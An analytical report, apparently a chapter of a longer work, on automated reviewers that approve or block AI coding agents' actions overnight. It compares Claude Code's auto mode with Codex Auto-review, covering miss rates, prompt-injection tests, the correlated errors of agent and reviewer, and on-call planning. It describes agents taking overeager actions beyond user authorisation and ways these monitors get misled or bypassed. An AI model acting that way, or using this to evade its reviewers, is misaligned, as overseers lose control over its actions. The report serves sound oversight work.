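Scerri and colleagues point out that a person handed many decisions at once is less likely to reply promptly to any of them. Their model treats each decision separately, so an agent that used it during a busy morning would overestimate its chance of getting an answer. Temporary steps can add to the problem if they all expire at once. If ten agents each take a step that postpones a decision until noon, the reviewer faces ten deadlines at noon, so some of those steps should last until the evening or the next day.

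## Automated reviewers when people are away

An automated reviewer allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. By answering requests overnight, it could spare an organisation most of the morning backlog. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode's catch rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer, while the testers' fell. If the software is good enough, having someone on duty may make little difference. The title *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this claim. The paper describes a reviewer that OpenAI built so that its coding agent, Codex, can run long tasks with nobody present.

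### How auto mode decides

Claude Code applies fixed rules before it sends an action to the classifier, the model that reviews actions in auto mode. According to Anthropic, an allow, ask or deny rule that matches an action usually determines the outcome immediately. Of the remaining actions, most reads and most edits in the working folder go ahead, and nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to let any code run, such as one that permits every Python command, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip review.

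The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions. It does not normally read the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not argue the classifier into approving something. It removed the results because a file or web page may contain instructions planted by an attacker to hijack the agent, a technique called prompt injection. Without this context, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, for example, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. But when Anthropic added the explanations and results, the classifier did worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised.

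Auto mode is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. By default, it treats only the working folder and the online copies of the project that were already set up as trusted, so a company has to list its other servers and storage. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* distinguishes soft denies from hard denies. A user can lift a soft deny, such as the one on production deployments, but not a hard deny. The built-in hard deny covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and organisations can add others. To take an action under a hard deny, the user must leave auto mode or run the command herself.

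A hard deny is a written rule that the classifier has to interpret, so the classifier can miss an action that the rule covers. In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. A deny rule in the permission settings is firmer, because the harness applies it before the action reaches the classifier.

The March version worked in two stages. A quick filter, which leaned towards blocking, checked every action that reached it, and the model then reasoned about the actions the filter had flagged.

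| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cuts false blocks from 85 to four per 1,000 harmless actions, but it also lets more harmful actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

A person gets involved again when an ask rule applies or, if a user is present, when the classifier has blocked too many actions. If the classifier returns no result, for example because the server's check timed out, Claude Code denies the action. That is a safe default for a single command, but an outage could interrupt every agent in the company at once.

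### Auto-review in Codex

Codex relies more on isolation. Its agent works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands, by default without network access. The agent has to request approval to do anything outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a second agent can answer this request instead of the user, without changing the sandbox's limits.

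| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Most actions other than reads and edits in the working folder | Requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits |
| What it reads | The user's messages, standing instructions and the agent's actions | The user's messages, and the agent's updates, actions and results |
| What it aims to block | Irreversible or destructive actions, and those directed outside the trusted environment | Leaks of private data, searches for credentials, weakened security and irreversible damage |
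| If it reaches no verdict | The action does not run | The agent receives a timeout notice, separate from a refusal |

Auto-review could often work out where a job's number came from, because it reads the results of earlier actions and can look up missing facts itself. It also reads text that could mislead it, which auto mode's classifier mostly avoids. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's testers found cases where Auto-review could be misled, and say that it does not guarantee security or protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

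After a refusal, the agent must find a safer way to continue or stop and ask the user. The user can approve the exact action for one retry, but Auto-review checks the retry too and can still refuse it. This second check is a useful precaution when the user has just woken up.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 without review, and Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Without Auto-review, all 720 would have interrupted someone. The sandbox removed 93% of the possible interruptions before any review, so an organisation that copied only the reviewer would see a different result.

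On synthetic tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by certain kinds of prompt injection. For real requests, OpenAI reports only an approval rate of 99.1%.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 on a scale of 0 to 10, where 7 corresponds to deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

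These are shares of flagged sessions only, and Anthropic does not report how often it flagged each kind. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 4% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 63 per 100,000 manual sessions and 96 per 100,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the result. The result reverses whenever auto mode sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual sessions. They might be, since an agent that works longer without interruption does more that could trigger a flag. But a longer session also contains more work, so the harm per action could still be lower.

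The two groups of users probably also differed. Auto mode was not yet the default, so people had to choose it, and some avoid it for their riskiest work. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many people do the same, manual sessions have more opportunities to damage a production system. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested, so this difference between users is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

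Using a model to grade the sessions can also bias the comparison. The classifier has already approved many of the harmful actions that remain in auto mode sessions. If the grading model misses the same kinds of harm as the classifier, it will overlook a larger share of the harm in those sessions than in manual ones, and auto mode will look safer than it is. Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with the model's grades.

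The comparison is consistent with the tester experiment, where both reviewers judged the same commands, but it cannot show that auto mode halves serious harm. A better study would randomly assign similar work to the two modes and have people grade the results without knowing which mode produced them.

### Tests by outsiders

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic had used some of the successful attacks to strengthen auto mode, its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of this test set consisted of attacks that Apollo had shown to Anthropic. The rest, which Anthropic never saw, is better evidence that the improvement was general. On those, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on them had also started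 at 12%, it would have ended at about 8%:

*0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 ≈ 0.08*

Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary work, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The rate for ordinary work could be higher, since an overeager action may look more reasonable than an attack.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) found that auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked when requests were deliberately ambiguous. Since the paper was published in April, Anthropic has given auto mode's classifier a newer model, more rules and more information about the project.

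Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves. Without Auto-review or the sandbox, 19% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so the two together stopped roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The 720 attempts were ten repeats of 72 scenarios, so the effective sample is smaller than 720.

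Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the zero. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) describes a small outside test in late August that did get past auto mode, and argues that agents still need isolation.

A reviewer that reads only a command's text may not be able to tell what the command will do, since that can depend on the files the command uses. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, ran an agent on 682 tasks that carried a risk of harm. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no approval step and in 14.8% with auto mode. They used an agent from another company and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so they tested auto mode's design rather than Anthropic's own service.

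Wu and colleagues' alternative runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, shows the reviewer what changed, and discards the changes if the reviewer objects. When it replaced the classifier in Claude Code, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%, and there were far fewer false blocks. In a second set of tasks, identical commands were harmful in one project and harmless in another. Their own reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks when it wasn't shown what changed, and 1.0% when it was. At night, avoiding false blocks matters almost as much as catching harm, because a wrongly blocked command may have to wait for a person. The method cannot undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, such as an email.

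### When the agent and its reviewer make the same mistake

A reviewer is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the agent. The chance that a harmful action goes ahead is

*P(agent attempts a harmful action) × P(reviewer misses it, if the agent attempts it)*

Suppose one in every 1,000 actions an agent attempts is harmful. If an automated reviewer misses 10% of these, one action in 10,000 does harm. But the agent usually attempts a harmful action because it has misjudged the action, and a reviewer that uses a similar model may misjudge it too. A reviewer that misses only 10% of the attacks in a test set could therefore miss half of the agent's mistakes, in which case one action in 2,000 would do harm.

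*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' errors are correlated, and much more strongly among accurate models and models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities grow. In auto mode, the classifier and the agent it checks come from the same developer. The classifier is Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and the agent is either the same model or another Claude model.

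Reading models' internal activity instead of their answers does not seem to make their errors less correlated. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairs of models judged the same claims, and the correlation between their errors was 0.25. The researchers then used probes, small programs that infer a judgement from a model's internal activity. The share of false claims that both members of a pair got wrong fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated, at 0.28. A model that checks another's work may share more errors with it than two models judging fixed claims share with each other.

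Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier should help, since a persuasive but mistaken argument then can't mislead both models. It doesn't help when both models lack the same knowledge. Of Anthropic's tests, the one with 52 real overeager actions comes closest to measuring shared errors. It produced the 17% miss rate, which may be too low because Anthropic could include only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later.

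People are not fully independent reviewers either. Anthropic's testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it missed.

Automated reviewers can also repeat a mistake across a whole company. If every agent uses the same classifier, they may all get the same wrong answer on the same night. When a human reviewer misunderstands a type of command, by contrast, a colleague may catch the next case.

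### Decisions that need someone's authority

Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents are designed to be flexible, so nobody can list all their possible actions and failures in advance. They conclude that people have to judge an agent's actions while it runs. An automated reviewer can do some of this judging, because it can apply a general rule to a case nobody foresaw. It has more trouble when the right answer depends on what somebody wants or on who has the authority to accept a risk.

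In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The agent could ask her during the day, but at night the classifier has only her earlier messages to use. If she never decided whether to allow the overwrite, even a better model could not infer her decision from those messages.

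Suppose an online shop fails at 3 a.m. and the repair requires a risky change to the production database. A classifier can check whether the company authorised the change in advance. If the company did not, someone with the authority to accept a loss of records has to decide whether restoring sales is worth that risk. Companies can make some of these decisions beforehand with an action envelope, but only for cases they expect.

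Users of auto mode already keep some decisions for themselves. The Nuro engineer with the overnight agents switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that he had set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These actions may be safe, but the users want to decide what goes out in their names.

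Anthropic's advice on auto mode has loosened since the launch. The March launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. By August, Anthropic was making it the default on most plans but still told users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Five requests a night

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions a night, and the automated reviewer blocks 20. The agents find another way in 15 of these cases, and the other five need a person. The table compares this with other arrangements, assuming each request takes two minutes. Its second and fourth rows use the proportions from OpenAI's example.

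| Arrangement | Requests for a person per night | Time to answer them | Chance of at least one request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 1,000 | 33 hours | 100% |
| A person approves only actions outside a sandbox | 72 | 2.4 hours | Almost 100% |
| Automated reviewer, five cases need a person | 5 | 10 minutes | 99% |
| Sandbox and Auto-review | 0.3 | Under a minute | 26% |

The last column assumes that requests arise independently. At an average of five requests a night, the company no longer needs a night shift of reviewers, but it can expect at least one request almost every night. Even at OpenAI's rate, requests would arrive on about one night in four.

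Many requests can wait until morning, but even if only one of the five is urgent on average, the person on call would get at least one urgent request on 63% of nights. Ten minutes per request is also too low an estimate, because the automated reviewer has already dealt with the routine cases. She may have to wake up, find out what the agent was doing, and decide something that neither the agent nor the reviewer could settle. If each of the five took half an hour, she would be busy for two and a half hours.

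The number of requests also depends on how much work the company gives its agents. If the company responds to the shorter queue by running ten times as many agents, she will again have 50 requests a night, ten of them urgent.

Most of the blocks she sees may be mistakes. If two in every 1,000 actions are harmful, a classifier with auto mode's March error rates would block more than twice as many harmless actions as harmful ones. She could easily get into the habit of approving blocked actions, just as people get used to dismissing other false alarms. Anthropic says repeated blocks on the same destination usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. Someone should correct the classifier's settings during the day so that the same false block doesn't wake her again.

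She also has to be able to stop an agent when the reviewer wrongly allows an action. The reviewer will not alert her to its own mistake, so the alert has to come from elsewhere, such as a monitor on the database. She needs a plan for when the reviewer is down, too. If Claude Code gets no verdicts, it denies the actions that need them, so she could suddenly have to handle all the urgent requests from a fleet that normally sends her five a night. Pausing the less important agents would be safer than switching off the checks.

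In the morning, someone should check a sample of the actions the automated reviewer allowed, since the list of blocked actions doesn't show which harmful ones it missed. The company can also test the reviewer by planting thousands of harmful actions, because software does not tire or become suspicious as a person might. The most useful tests would come from mistakes the company's own agents have made.
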